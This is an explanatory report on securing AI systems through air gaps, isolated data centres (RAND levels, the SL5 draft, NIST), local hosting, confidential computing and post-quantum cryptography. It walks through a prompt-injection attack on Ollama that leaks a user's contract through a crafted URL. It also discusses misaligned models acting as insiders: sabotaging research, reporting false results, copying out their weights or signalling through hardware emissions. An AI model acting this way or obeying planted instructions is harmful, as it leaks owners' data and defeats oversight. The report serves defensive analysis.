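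Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and others have sent data across air gaps in laboratories through unintended physical signals, at speeds from a few bits an hour to thousands of bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key takes a quarter of a second to send and a terabyte takes about 250 years. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such signals and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

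That advice is reasonable, but the survey covers only attacks that somebody discovered. Isolated machines send no reports to security companies, and several of the 17 went unnoticed for years. For three of them, ESET had only leaked documents, not a sample of the malware. An attack through physical signals would leave no infected drive behind and might be even harder to find.

An agent on an isolated machine is in a similar position to the malware on the inner computer. It can write to any drive that staff plug in, but something outside has to act on what it wrote. In the known cases, this was usually malware that the attacker had already placed on a connected machine. A connected AI agent that reads the exported files could replace that malware if it followed an instruction in the isolated agent's text. An owner who gives an isolated agent's reports to another agent has to treat those reports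 as untrusted input.

### The live connection and the carried one

If an air-gapped machine has no cable or radio link to the outside, directly or through another machine, and nobody outside can read its physical signals, an agent on it can exchange data with the outside only through something a person carries, such as a drive. The air gap does not restrict what is on that drive.

Carrying files across an air gap is slow, and people can count the transfers. This helps against adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues, which depend on seeing the target's response to each attempt. The attacker sees a response only when an approved file carries it out, if at all. But an attacker with a copy of the same model can still test attacks outside the gap, and one imported archive may contain thousands of documents, each with its own planted sentence.

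## AI data centres with no outside connection

An air gap around one computer stops an agent on it from sending files out over a network. The developer of a leading AI model has to isolate much more, because thousands of processors, the staff who work on the model and the machines where its agents run experiments all need to exchange data. The most valuable data inside are the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

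### RAND's five security levels

Plans for such data centres usually refer to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
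| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups for whom this target has low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Dedicated teams that tailor their research to one target |

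RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery, tapped cables and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) meant to stop attackers who could feasibly use the method it blocks. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave.

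The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, so their estimates are least certain at the levels where isolation matters most. RAND's researchers also assumed that developers usually have to keep a commercial model online, which limits how far they can isolate it.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different case, that of a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model is worth more for its work inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. Such a model could do much of its work without an internet connection. The draft, version 0.1, was published in March 2026 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that engineers and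 security strategists founded in 2025.

The adversary in the draft is comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything published. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The developer must protect the weights, research software, and the model's inputs and outputs from them.

The draft's SL5 Network, on which the developer trains and uses its models, has no connection to outside networks. It may include several sites joined by encrypted links. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded enclosure with interlocking doors. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

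Inside this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, for example to train or run the model. The real air gap is at the edge of the larger network, but Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped as well. This is a loose use of the term, because code and requests enter an enclave through controlled interfaces and the model's output comes out, which is closer to a filtered connection with limited speed.

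Suppose the developer asks the model for a better training method. The model, running in an enclave, writes code for an experiment. The code runs outside the enclave on a confined machine in the wider network, with few privileges and no direct access to the weights. The results go back into the enclave, where the model plans its next experiment. Researchers can work quickly because experimental code does not need the testing and approval that the draft requires for code inside an enclave.

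### Code and data going in

The machines in an enclave run only programs on an approved list. Staff test each program and sign it with a cryptographic key, and the AI chips check the signature before they run it. Nobody may write and run code interactively there.

A signature shows that somebody approved a program, but approved programs may still leak data in combination. One permitted operation might copy weights into a part of memory, and another might then send out the contents of that memory. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The chip's built-in software could enforce an approved order of operations, or engineers could merge several operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either method would work for ordinary training.

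Data from outside goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors search it for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) and code written to fool an AI reviewer. The draft's detailed rules require people to review only what the detectors flag or fail to process, and allow them to check just a sample of that, so no one is required to examine an attack that the detectors miss. The draft's overview, however, implies that people review everything.

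Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues support this conclusion. The draft requires developers to invest in better detection, but a breakthrough may never come. A developer should therefore expect some planted instructions to reach the model, so the security of the weights depends on what can leave the data centre.

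### The cap on outbound traffic

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how many bits can leave per second. An intruder who takes over every computer in the enclave still cannot exceed this limit, provided that nobody can reconfigure the hardware from inside. The cap slows a leak even if nobody recognizes it, because encrypting the weights or disguising them as ordinary output does not make them smaller.

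The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits.

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 16 trillion | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| The weights compressed to four bits per parameter | 4 trillion | 7 minutes | 46 days |
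| A 20-page description of the model's design | 480,000 | 0.05 milliseconds | Half a second |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 0.00003 milliseconds | 0.26 milliseconds |

Compression reduces a model's quality, but a thief may accept a slightly worse model to wait 46 days instead of 185. A thief who already has an earlier version may need only the differences between the two versions, which could be smaller still.

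These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would leave no room for the model's legitimate output, and somebody would probably notice. If the thief hides the leak in 1 per cent of the traffic, the full weights take about 50 years and the compressed ones almost 13. Monitoring therefore makes the cap far more effective, but the cap still limits the leak if monitoring fails.

The cap also restricts legitimate work. A link of 1 Mbit/s carries about 20,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a small research team. But 10,000 copies of the model, each writing 40 words a second, would need about 19 Mbit/s, and a link that fast could carry the full weights out in less than ten days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing the output before it leaves, for instance by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the results. If only one word in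 twenty leaves the enclave, the output of all 10,000 copies fits within 1 Mbit/s.

All of this depends on the weights being much larger than the output the developer needs. The draft states this and calls for other controls where the assumption doesn't hold.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A cap on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights by months does not protect a key, which can get out in under a millisecond. The model's architecture, the design a developer chooses before training, is also small. RAND's 2024 report notes that an engineer can memorise it and leave with it, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, concludes that a developer might need isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication to protect research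 ideas from the most capable states.

The model's answers are valuable too, because they can be used to train a cheaper model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Over 185 days, a 1 Mbit/s link could carry 2 terabytes of answers. For comparison, RAND's 2024 report cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. The cap applies equally to answers meant for ordinary use and answers collected for distillation.

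However, a key that leaves an enclave reaches only the wider SL5 Network, which has no outside connection. Somebody would still have to carry it out of the building, tap a link between sites or pick up a physical signal. The cap can't protect small secrets, so the outer air gap and the people who guard it have to.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might send messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware. Their draft therefore requires shielded racks for enclave machines that process protected models. The racks must weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, although the researchers have not settled whether developers need the full amount.

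### Links between sites

A cable between two sites may run through places that the developer does not control. At each such connection, the draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. One device encrypts the data and the next encrypts the result. If an eavesdropper finds a flaw in one manufacturer's product, the other's encryption still protects the data. Using different manufacturers helps less if both products contain the same flawed component, and not at all if an intruder controls a computer that handles the data before encryption.

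Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even several good encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state. They forbid any direct network connection between enclaves, and each enclave must fit within a single facility. If a transfer exceeds the outbound cap, staff must move it on encrypted drives.

Having no outside connection conflicts with how some developers train large models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft joins data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in nearly real time. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves at different sites would have to exchange large updates by courier. The draft offers one speculative alternative, which is to train with the sites synchronizing once a day.

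Drives can carry plenty of data, since a daily delivery of 2 terabytes matches a steady link of about 185 Mbit/s. The main difficulty is the delay, because the processors in a conventional training run exchange results constantly. The drives also create a way around the cap, since one could hold the entire model. To guard against a single dishonest employee, the draft requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

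### When the model is the insider

Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data centre. Their version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this threat, but they expect to address it in later versions. For now they rely on the defences against states, which overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned models.

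A bandwidth cap of 1 Mbit/s limits how fast data can be exfiltrated, whether by a spy or by the model itself. The defences do much less against sabotage, because the model is an approved part of the enclave and a signature on the program that runs it does not guarantee anything about what the model will write. A model that does AI research could report false results or leave a subtle flaw in a training program. If staff then approve that program for use in an enclave, it will be validly signed despite the flaw, so the developer depends on the reviewers to find it.

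The confined machines outside the enclaves also need care, because a research network probably contains many shared services like the one OpenAI's agents exploited.

The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether a company's certification of its own building gives outsiders any real assurance. Another open question in the draft is whether manufacturers will deliver suitable chips in time, including chips that keep their contents secret from the computer they are attached to.

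### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's report of August 2026 proposes a more specialized building, a secure inference data centre. It only runs models that developers have already trained, so it doesn't need to support research on new ones. It is meant to defend against the same SL5 adversaries. The design uses diodes and strict partitioning, along with formally verified protocols that carry data between the partitions. Engineers must prove mathematically that these protocols meet their specification.

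A model that answers questions needs a path in and a path out. Two data diodes pointing in opposite directions can provide these paths, but they are only as safe as the rules that decide what may pass, which is why verifying those rules matters. Proofs are practical only if the rules stay simple. Keeping the software fixed also helps, because every change could require new proofs.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how to design such a building. Comer works at RAND, and the slides predate its report by a few months. Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent, wrote out the steps the data centre had to perform, and then removed every step and feature it could do without. The result is a custom system with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. It accepts only restricted physical inputs, and its users have to tolerate delays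 and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

Such a design makes the security claim easier to check, but it excludes many ordinary uses of AI, such as a public chatbot or a programming agent that needs new software packages every hour. RAND's report recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says developers could build it today with proven technology. The SL5 draft supports continuing research and much more varied software, but it depends on chips that may not arrive in time.

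### NIST's draft for connected data centres

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for NIST, the US standards agency, which published it in July 2026 as an initial draft of Special Publication 800-239. They describe data centres that serve outside users and have four zones, for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone connects to outside networks, receives users' requests and imports data. The main protections are monitoring, logging, repeated identity checks and human approval for critical actions.

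Guo and Tomlinson's draft makes isolation optional. They say that operators sometimes need a physical air gap to protect training data, and that some high-security centres can limit the speed of traffic in and out. Their draft, like the SL5 document, classifies AI agents as potential insiders because the agents act autonomously.

Under zero trust, an attacker who compromises a component authorized to read the weights could still steal the model, because the component's requests would pass the identity checks. The claim that zero trust prevents theft even after one component is compromised is therefore too optimistic.

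Each server contains a small separate processor that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change how it starts up and install low-level software. This processor has its own network and works independently of the server's operating system. A data centre is therefore not air-gapped if its owner disconnects the servers but leaves this management network connected to the outside.

| | SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data centre | NIST's draft |
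|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop, train and use models internally | Run trained models | Train models and serve outside users |
| Outside connection | None, apart from encrypted links between its own sites | Limited, with one-way hardware | Open to users and outside data through the access zone |
| Software | Approved programs in enclaves, freer use elsewhere | Fixed | Varied and frequently updated |
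| Limit on outgoing data | Hardware cap on each enclave | Diodes and verified protocols | Speed limits at some high-security centres |

NIST's draft covers only the computing environment. A separate project will cover the site, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff. NIST's recommendations are therefore much narrower than the SL5 draft's. Many of them would still be useful inside an isolated network.

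### From drafts to buildings

The public plans are at an early stage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier report that found neither existing data centres nor AI developers could keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise puts current best practice below SL5. The agenda for a July NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a separate RAND standard for SL3 and a new rulebook for secure work areas in AI data centres.

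Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the acknowledgements, a listed name does not necessarily mean endorsement. The Task Force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. RAND's report of August 2026 still recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that its own proposal had not reached construction. A developer could nevertheless have committed to an isolated facility without announcing it.

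Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that on the current course developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The models the draft was written for would then be in use before the buildings meant to contain them were ready.

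## Keeping data and models on the owner's premises

Few organizations could build a data centre like the one in the SL5 draft, but many can run a model on their own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can use those models without sending data to an AI company. The company then cannot read, keep or lose the data, but an agent running on the owner's hardware may still send it to somebody else.

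### Who can read the data

People use "local" and "sovereign" for several arrangements that protect data from different people. Data residency means that a provider stores the data in a particular country or region. Legal sovereignty concerns which states' courts and agencies can demand the data. Residency does not determine this, because a court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data it keeps abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for American providers.

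Self-hosting means the data's owner runs the model, possibly on machines rented from a cloud company. On-premises operation means the owner also physically controls the hardware. Air-gapped operation also removes every network connection to the outside.

| Arrangement | Provider and its staff | Courts | An intruder | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Can read the data | Local courts, and foreign ones with power over the provider | Anyone who breaks into the provider or the owner's account | Reads what its task needs and can send it out through its tools |
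| Legal sovereignty | Can read the data | Only the chosen state's courts | The same | The same |
| Self-hosting in a cloud | The model's developer cannot read it, but the cloud company usually can | Courts with power over the owner or the cloud company | Anyone who breaks into the rented machines | The same |
| On-premises | No outside provider; the owner's administrators can read it | Courts with power over the owner | Anyone who gets into the owner's network or building | The same |
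| Air-gapped | As on-premises | As on-premises | Someone in the building, or malware on a carried drive | Reads what its task needs but has no network to send it over |

The agent can read the data under all of these arrangements, because it has to open a file to work on it. Only the air gap changes what it can do next. An owner can weaken any of the arrangements by accident, for instance by letting a supplier maintain an on-premises machine remotely.

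### The Lincoln Laboratory's case for an air gap

In February 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, published an argument for the last row. In their report for the US Air Force's AI Accelerator, Viggh and Tsagaratos warn that the provider of a cloud model sees everything its customers ask, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also worry about prompt injection, about hidden biases in a model that could influence official reports and decisions, and about relying on foreign companies for intelligence work. They recommend air-gapped models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

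Only some of these risks call for an air gap. If Samsung's staff had used an on-premises model, even one without an air gap, their code would not have gone to OpenAI. Isolating the network does not remove a hidden bias, which is part of the model's weights, but it does prevent the supplier from changing the model without the owner's knowledge. The air gap matters most for planted instructions, which can still arrive in imported documents but cannot make the agent leak anything over a network.

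The legal part of the argument is weaker. Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as an example of a data localization law, but the regulation allows personal data to be moved abroad under certain conditions.

An air gap also protects only the copy of the data or model behind it. American nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that the research environments around them are less restricted. These environments often contain AI training systems, data preparation areas and cloud collaboration tools.

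### A court order against a provider's promise

Customers of a cloud service depend on the provider to delete their data as promised. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep deleted conversations, because the New York Times and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement thought the conversations might contain evidence.

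According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of its models by other companies' software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI does not store their prompts or the answers. OpenAI kept its word to the other users, since its policy already made an exception for legal obligations, but their deleted chats stayed on its servers because of a lawsuit to which they were not parties.

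Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. TechRound quotes an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depended on where the user was, so paying for storage in a particular country would not have qualified a customer for it.

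In a separate dispute, the court made OpenAI give the publishers access to 20 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that Stein accepted the users' privacy interests as sincere but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the evidence gave enough protection. Stein also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their words to OpenAI.

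In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers have since asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs. OpenAI denies violating a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The main case was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

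When a company runs a model on its own premises, no outside provider holds the logs, but a court can still order the company to preserve and produce them. The company would at least know about the order and could contest it. It could also decide in advance how much its machines record, within any record-keeping rules that apply.

### Local data is not isolated data

Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against flaws in AI products, shows how Ollama's desktop app could leak a user's documents. For example, a confidential contract could leak if the user uploads it and then asks the model to explain an online guide.

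1. The app fetches the guide, which contains a hidden instruction in tiny white letters on a white background.
2. The model, running on the user's own machine, mistakes the text for an instruction. It composes a web address on the attacker's site and adds passages from the contract to the end.
3. The app's web tool requests that address, without asking the user for approval.
4. The attacker's server records the request, including the passages from the contract.

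The contract left the user's computer even though the model ran locally. Turning off the web tool would not have been enough to prevent leaks, because the app also displayed web content and images that the model wrote into its answers. The attack on ChatGPT's memory used an image to send data out. The hidden instruction could also arrive in a downloaded file. PromptArmor reported the flaws in December 2025 and published them in May 2026, after Ollama's developers had not replied to the report or to four reminders.

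PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* lists 20 vulnerabilities the company found in AI products, none of which arose from where the model ran. By its descriptions, eight involved interfaces that displayed external images, and ten involved human approval that was weak or that the attack bypassed. PromptArmor chose the list from its own findings and has a product to sell, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each flaw is. The Ollama attack supports the main point well enough without these counts.

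The owner of an on-premises model also takes over work that a provider used to do, such as checking model files for malware and keeping the service from being overloaded. A firewall that blocked all outbound traffic from the machine would have stopped the leaks from Ollama, but it would also have disabled web search. Keeping web search available safely requires a more complex design.

### One person's setup

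Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to keep as much as possible on his own laptop without disconnecting it from the internet. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he describes running Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on a laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics processor. The model produces about 90 tokens a second, and he finds anything below 50 too annoying to use.

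A program called pi turns the model into an agent by giving it tools. Buterin mostly runs it inside a sandbox made with bubblewrap, a Linux program. The agent can access one folder and any other files he allows, and he chooses which services on the laptop it may contact.

One of these services is a program Buterin wrote to handle his email and his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. The program lets the agent read messages and write to Buterin himself. Before the agent can write to anyone else, he has to approve the message in a window that displays it. The program acts as a reference monitor for outgoing messages, as long as the sandbox gives the agent no other way into his accounts. When he tested it with a scam email, the model refused to help the first time but only warned him the second, which is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

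The approval step does not cover everything that leaves the laptop. Buterin's agent can also search the web, and a search query can carry a sentence from a private message just as an email can. He suggests a possible extension in which only agents without internet access could read his messages. He keeps reference material on the laptop so that he searches less often. This reduces what he reveals to search engines, but it would not stop a planted instruction from making the agent run a search. He also uses Anthropic's Claude for programming problems that the local model cannot solve, so some of his work still goes to a provider.

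Buterin's approval step avoids a weakness of the programming agent Amp, which could edit its own list of permitted commands. The program that asks for confirmation runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change it. Buterin could still approve a bad message by mistake. He hopes that people and models fail in different ways, so that requiring both to agree is safer than relying on either alone. He also warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure.

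### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a compromise for owners who need a stronger model than they can run themselves. They send their data to someone else's machine, where a hardware-protected area called an enclave is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but not during processing, because a model has to work on readable text. There are methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for models of this size.

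In one of the paper's designs, a request goes through these steps:

1. The hardware computes a digest of the program in the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a document containing the digest and the public key, and this signed proof of what code is running is called an attestation.
3. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program it expects.
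4. It encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key. The provider's other machines pass the prompt along without being able to read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The same technique can hide the weights from whoever owns the hardware. A key server releases the decryption key only to an enclave with the right attestation. An AI company could therefore install a closed model on a customer's premises, where the customer keeps the data but cannot copy the weights.

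An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone who relies on the attestation to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a build process that others can repeat, to confirm that the running program matches that code. Buyers should also ask where the prompt is decrypted, because in some services the provider decrypts it before passing it to the enclave and can therefore read it. The key server is another weak point. An intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company may be able to decrypt the weights simply by changing a policy.

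In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a private chat prototype using NVIDIA's H100 processor and an AMD processor with enclave support. With a model of 32 billion parameters and long prompts, the protection added less than 1 per cent to the response time, after an initial check of two to six seconds. Their design requires users to trust the chip makers but not the cloud provider. Their demonstration, however, did require trust in Microsoft's Azure, because users could not inspect the closed-source Azure software it ran on. They warn that nobody has audited the prototype.

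The security claim also depends on the machine's physical safety. In 2025 researchers placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 3. Both companies replied that they had not designed these products to withstand such physical attacks. Buterin wrote in April 2026 that enclaves get "broken all the time", but he still thinks they greatly reduce leaks if users check the attestation themselves.

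These attacks are a problem because the provider has the machine in its own building. An enclave still helps against network intruders and employees with only remote access, but it is weaker against a provider willing to open the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's 2024 report requires enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to include protection against physical attacks.

Confidential computing would also help in a case like the New York Times's, because a provider that cannot read the prompts cannot hand over readable copies. A court might order the provider to run a program that keeps readable copies, but that program would have a different digest, and a user's computer that accepts only the old digest would refuse to send it anything.

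However, an enclave does not control what happens to the answer after sending it. If the app on the user's computer decrypts the answer and loads an attacker's image, the data leaks out, just as it did from Ollama.

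## Post-quantum cryptography

An air gap or an on-premises machine protects data only while it stays inside. Traffic between two sites and updates from a supplier pass through places the owner doesn't control, so the owner depends on cryptography to protect them. A large quantum computer would break much of the cryptography now in use. Post-quantum cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe would resist attacks by a quantum computer.

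### Why some ciphers fail and others hold

A symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt or sign. Two computers with no shared secret normally use public-key methods to agree on a symmetric key, which they then use to encrypt the data. An attacker who breaks the key agreement can read all the data encrypted with that key.

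In RSA, a widely used public-key method, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find them by finding what Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) calls a hidden periodicity. If you raise a number to successive powers and divide each by N, the remainders eventually repeat. With N = 15 and the number 7, they run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15.

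An ordinary computer cannot find the period in a reasonable time when N is 2,048 bits long. A quantum computer can process a vast number of powers in superposition and use interference to find the period. Quantum hardware is still far from doing this at a useful scale. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), 15 was the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without cheating.

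Elliptic-curve cryptography has the same weakness. The private key is the number of times one must add a starting point on a curve to itself to reach the public point. A version of Shor's algorithm recovers that number by finding a period.

Nobody knows of a similar period in AES. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which finds a key in roughly the square root of the number of steps needed to try every key. Finding a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and a 256-bit key about 2¹²⁸. The steps have to run mostly one after another, so extra machines help less than they would in an ordinary search. Grover's algorithm therefore poses little threat to data encrypted with 256-bit keys.

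### How large a quantum computer it would take

Estimates of how many qubits a quantum computer would need to break 2,048-bit RSA encryption have fallen quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an earlier estimate of 20 million physical qubits, the individual hardware units of a quantum computer, running for 8 hours. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that about 23,000 qubits could do it in 3.14 days, or 611,000 in 1.25 hours. This calculation assumes that the computer uses cat qubits, a special kind of qubit, and that one of the two main types of error never occurs.

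The 256-bit elliptic curves in common use are an easier target. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break one in minutes, assuming error rates and wiring like those Google has demonstrated on small chips. The paper describes this approach as more feasible than the "Pinnacle" design, which would break RSA with fewer than 100,000 qubits but would need each qubit to connect to ten others and would run for nearly a month. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine using single atoms as qubits would need 19,000 to 26,000 of them to break a curve, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

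Existing machines are much smaller. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Many physical qubits are needed to make one reliable "logical" qubit. The best demonstrations have reached about 100 logical qubits, but attacking an elliptic curve needs at least 1,200. The number of physical qubits is therefore a poor guide to when these attacks will become possible. Better algorithms have also lowered most estimates of the qubits needed, without any change in hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November 2026 that used AI to make the attack on RSA even more efficient.

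### Traffic recorded today

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic now, store it and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms later does not protect traffic that has already been copied.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the owner needs to replace the old algorithms, and z the years until an attacker has a suitable quantum computer. Some data will become readable too early if

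x + y > z

Suppose the data must stay secret for 15 years, migration takes 5, and the quantum computer arrives in 10. The last data sent under the old algorithms leave in year 5 and should stay secret until year 20, but the attacker can read them from year 10, so they are exposed for 15 + 5 − 10 = 10 years. Data sent today are exposed for only 5 years. Even if the owner could migrate overnight, traffic that an attacker has already recorded would still be exposed for those 5 years.

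The risk depends heavily on how long the data must stay secret. Suppose migrating to post-quantum cryptography takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break current encryption is 10 years away. If a model will be obsolete in 3 years, its weights will no longer need protection by then, since 3 + 5 is less than 10. The medical records used to train it may need protection for a patient's whole life. The quantum computer's arrival date is the least certain of these numbers, so an owner with long-lived secrets does better to shorten the migration than to argue about the date.

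Unlike encrypted data, a recorded signature contains no secret to read later. Forging one requires a working quantum computer, so the owner usually has until year z to replace the algorithm.

### Agreeing on a key with noisy equations

In 2024 NIST published three post-quantum standards. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes ML-KEM, which is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which are for signatures.

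ML-KEM relies on systems of linear equations with small errors added. In ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version, the private key contains 768 small unknown numbers, and the public key gives 768 equations in them. A computer could solve these equations by school algebra if they had no errors, but each time it combines equations to eliminate an unknown, the errors grow, until they hide the answer.

An example with one unknown shows how two machines can use such equations to share a secret bit. The machines replace each result with its remainder after division by 3,329, the number that ML-KEM uses.

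1. **Make the keys.** The receiver picks a random number A = 1234, a small secret s = 2 and a small error e = 1. It computes t = A·s + e = 2469 and publishes A and t.
2. **Hide a bit.** The sender wants to share the bit 1. It picks small random numbers r = 3, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, and sends two values. The first is u = A·r + e₁ = 372. The second is v = t·r + e₂ + 1665 = 2415, where 1,665 is about half of 3,329 and stands for a 1. For a 0, the sender would add nothing.
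3. **Recover it.** The receiver computes v − s·u = 2415 − 744 = 1671. This is close to 1,665 and far from 0, so the bit is 1. The 6 left over comes from the small errors.
4. **Derive the key.** In the real scheme the machines share 256 bits in this way and hash them into a symmetric key. The receiver also repeats the sender's calculation and refuses to use the bits if the result differs, because an attacker could otherwise learn about s by sending altered messages.

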